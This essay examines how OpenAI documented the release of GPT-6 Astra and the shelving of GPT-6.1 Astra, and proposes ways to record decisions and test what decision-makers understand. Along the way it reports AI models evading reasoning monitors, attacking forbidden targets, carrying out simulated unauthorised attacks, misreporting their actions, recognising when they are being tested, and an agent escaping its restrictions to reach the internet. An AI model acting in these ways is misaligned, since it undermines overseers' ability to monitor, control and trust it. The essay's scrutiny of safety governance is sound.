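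Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Test conditions may explain why these results differed from OpenAI's. Irregular's tests had no public internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents.

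The first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, so two successes at OpenAI and none at Irregular leave some doubt about whether it was met. OpenAI chose the stricter label and published the finding that counted against that choice, but it did not explain how it had weighed the two sets of results.

OpenAI was also fairly open about a misleadingly high score. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but the company warned that some of those flaws were probably in the model's training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different one from memory. On newer flaws, disclosed after Astra's training data ended, its success rate was 31.5%. The two tests are scored differently, so the gap does not measure how much Astra had memorised.

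OpenAI concluded that Astra was below the Critical level for biology partly because it did not reach the thresholds on any of the four tests, three of which were new. One test involved predicting how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve. OpenAI chose the threshold for that test using a statistical baseline, internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

OpenAI says it was working on replacements for its older tests before it began testing Astra. It doesn't say whether it had also set the new thresholds before seeing Astra's scores, as preregistration would require. The virus result, at least, was not close to the threshold. A score of 9.40 or lower would have crossed it, and the best version of Astra scored 12.58.

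### How the public documents compare with a useful record

The table checks what OpenAI published about Astra against the contents of a useful record.

| What a useful record contains | What OpenAI published about Astra |
|---|---|
| Rejected options | Delays and phased access, but no comparison with a later or narrower release |
| Uncertainty | Described openly and often in detail |
| Assumptions and reasons for them | Some, such as that someone making a biological weapon would need repeated help |
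| Dated evidence | Dates of publication and correction, but few dates for individual tests |
| Dissent and replies | None from inside the company |
| Conditions for reversal | Continued testing, but no result that would make OpenAI withdraw the model |
| Name and time | The Safety Advisory Group and "leadership"; no individuals and no time of decision |

OpenAI was the most open about uncertainty. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, warned that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Astra has more control over that reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The NRC omitted a comparable admission about the risk at Davis-Besse from its later assessment.

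OpenAI had reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that by the end of September, the UK's AI Security Institute had found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers, though the institute stressed that the attacks were simulated. The two results could both be accurate, because the tests were different. But OpenAI had not written down in advance what would reverse its decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the institute's finding should have done so.

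The evidence that OpenAI's decision-makers saw is also hard to identify. In one test, the company planted forbidden targets near very difficult tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its assigned work. On 1 September, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone after these targets in 56% of tests. The figure was 55.4% in the system card and 59.6% for a slightly updated version in an appendix added on 22 September. In its launch post, OpenAI gave 48% for what appears to be the same test or a similar one. Astra's figure was zero each time, so the differences do not affect the comparison, but a reader cannot tell which figure the Safety Advisory Group had.

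OpenAI keeps a dated log of changes to the system card. On 9 September, for example, it expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. On 22 September, it corrected some health scores from a misconfigured test. Keeping this log is good practice, but OpenAI describes the changes in it without showing the original text.

The separate safety overview happens to preserve some of that text. The current system card repeats the overview's summary of Astra's alignment but adds a sentence about the limits created by "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. OpenAI presumably added the sentence on 9 September, so people who read only the current card could think it was there at release.

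### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but decided not to. In late September, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told The Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose its actions, and it was more deceptive than its predecessor.

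Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also improved by becoming less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that Jain described the problem as a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. OpenAI planned to investigate why the model had become worse at respecting limits. Three days before the Journal's report, OpenAI had disclosed that a different model, an agent in training, had reached the internet through a gap in its restrictions.

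These reasons fit OpenAI's promise, made after it withdrew the GPT-4o update, to treat deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch. Other pressures could also have contributed, including public attention to the company's recent security incidents and calls across the industry for slower development.

The public knows much less about this decision than about the release of GPT-6 Astra. Jain gave reasons but not test scores, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether GPT-6 Astra passed by a wide margin. Developers have little reason to publish a full report on a model they don't release, but a short one would show what standard a model must meet for release, which outsiders can't learn from successful releases alone.

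As with a plant shutdown, nobody will find out whether releasing this version would have caused harm. People inside the company may later think the delay was unnecessary, especially if a competitor releases something similar without trouble. A dated record of the failed tests would help them judge whether the concern was reasonable.

### What outsiders cannot see

The safeguards section of the Astra system card summarizes an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI says the full report informed both the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the company leaders' decision. The release therefore had a written basis, but the public cannot check when staff wrote the report, whether anyone disagreed with it, or whether the leaders already had a release date in mind.

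The appendix for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two less capable models released later in September, describes their internal report and its role in almost identical words. Standard wording saves time and may be accurate in each case, but readers can learn little from it about how much discussion took place.

OpenAI says it withholds details of its safeguards because attackers could use those details to get around them. It also says it withholds the names of products in which Astra found flaws because the makers may not have fixed the flaws yet. It has shared its detailed scenarios for biological attacks with selected outside experts but not with the public.

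These are good reasons to withhold test details, but they apply less to how the company made the decision. If a member of the Safety Advisory Group had wanted to wait another week, publishing that fact would not help a hacker. Publishing an objection that described a specific weakness might, but the company could publish the number of objections and withhold their content. A better argument against publishing even the number is that advisers might object less freely if they expected journalists to ask about their objections.

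On release day, a company could also publish a digital fingerprint of its internal report, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file changes. The code reveals nothing about the contents, but an investigator who later obtained the report could use it to check that nobody had altered the report since the release. This check would not show whether the report was honest or complete.

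Confidentiality also affects companies that build products with these models. A manufacturer that uses an AI model to write software for its machines has to argue that the software is safe, and could use the developer's safety case as part of that argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers do not currently make such cases available.

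### Whether the decision-maker understands the documents

Even with full access, an investigator might not learn whether the person who approved a release understood the file. A good safety case used to be reasonable evidence that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues argue that this is becoming less true because pressure on developers to move quickly leaves less time for scrutiny, and because AI systems can now produce documents that seem coherent even though no person has worked through the argument.

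AI drafting makes the problem of delegated writing worse. An investigator can question an engineer who drafted a manager's reasons, but if an AI system writes the draft and a busy executive skims it, perhaps nobody has noticed its weak points. A developer could also use the model under review to help draft the case for releasing it. AI-drafted documents can be long, prompt and correctly dated, so these features become weaker evidence of careful thought.

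A ban on AI drafting would probably be hard to enforce, and AI systems can also find gaps that people miss. The proposal from Barrett and colleagues is to examine the decision-maker as well as the documents. The decision-maker would write a "personal understanding statement", which makes the claim that their understanding is sufficient for a particular decision and supports it with evidence. They would have to show that they understand four things:

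- the system and the setting in which people will use it
- the justification for believing it is safe
- the decision itself and its context, well enough to be accountable for the outcome
- why they framed the decision that way, for example as a choice between releasing now and releasing later

The decision-maker must be able to explain each of these four subjects, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it, which makes 20 combinations of subject and ability. They also list what they do not understand and whether it matters.

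Suppose an executive is about to approve the invented model whose weapons filter stopped 97% of dangerous requests in English. A colleague asks the executive to predict the figure for Korean before seeing it. An executive who predicts 97% again may have read the file without understanding how the filter works. Predicting a much lower figure, because the developer trained the filter mostly on English, shows an understanding of something the file may not mention.

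The statement also has a place for "felt unease", which the decision-maker can use to look for reasons the safety argument might be wrong. Cushman's argument that instincts can carry useful information supports this, as does the experience with GPT-4o, where some testers thought the model felt slightly off but had no test result to cite. A form with a place for unease would have let them record that concern and prompted the person approving the launch to look into it.

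### What the two trials left untested

Barrett and colleagues tried their method on two cases. In the first, they analysed the roles of people at a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside humans. They considered the danger of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. In the second, they applied the method to the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the evidence is far less certain and the stakes are much higher.

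The researchers found that they could apply the method to both cases, and using it led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument as they went along. This is encouraging, since writing is most useful when it can still change the plan. But they had helped to design the method they were judging, and they did not report a comparison with teams that used an ordinary safety case.

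They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but did not ask anyone to take them, so it is unknown whether a busy executive would have time for the tests, or whether people who pass understand the system better than people who fail. The trials could not show whether the statements lead to safer releases.

A next step would be to give several executives the same file with a serious flaw planted in it, and see whether those who do well on the tests are more likely to find the flaw. Executives could prepare for the tests by having an AI system write their answers. Predictions would be the hardest part to fake, as long as the results aren't in the file yet.
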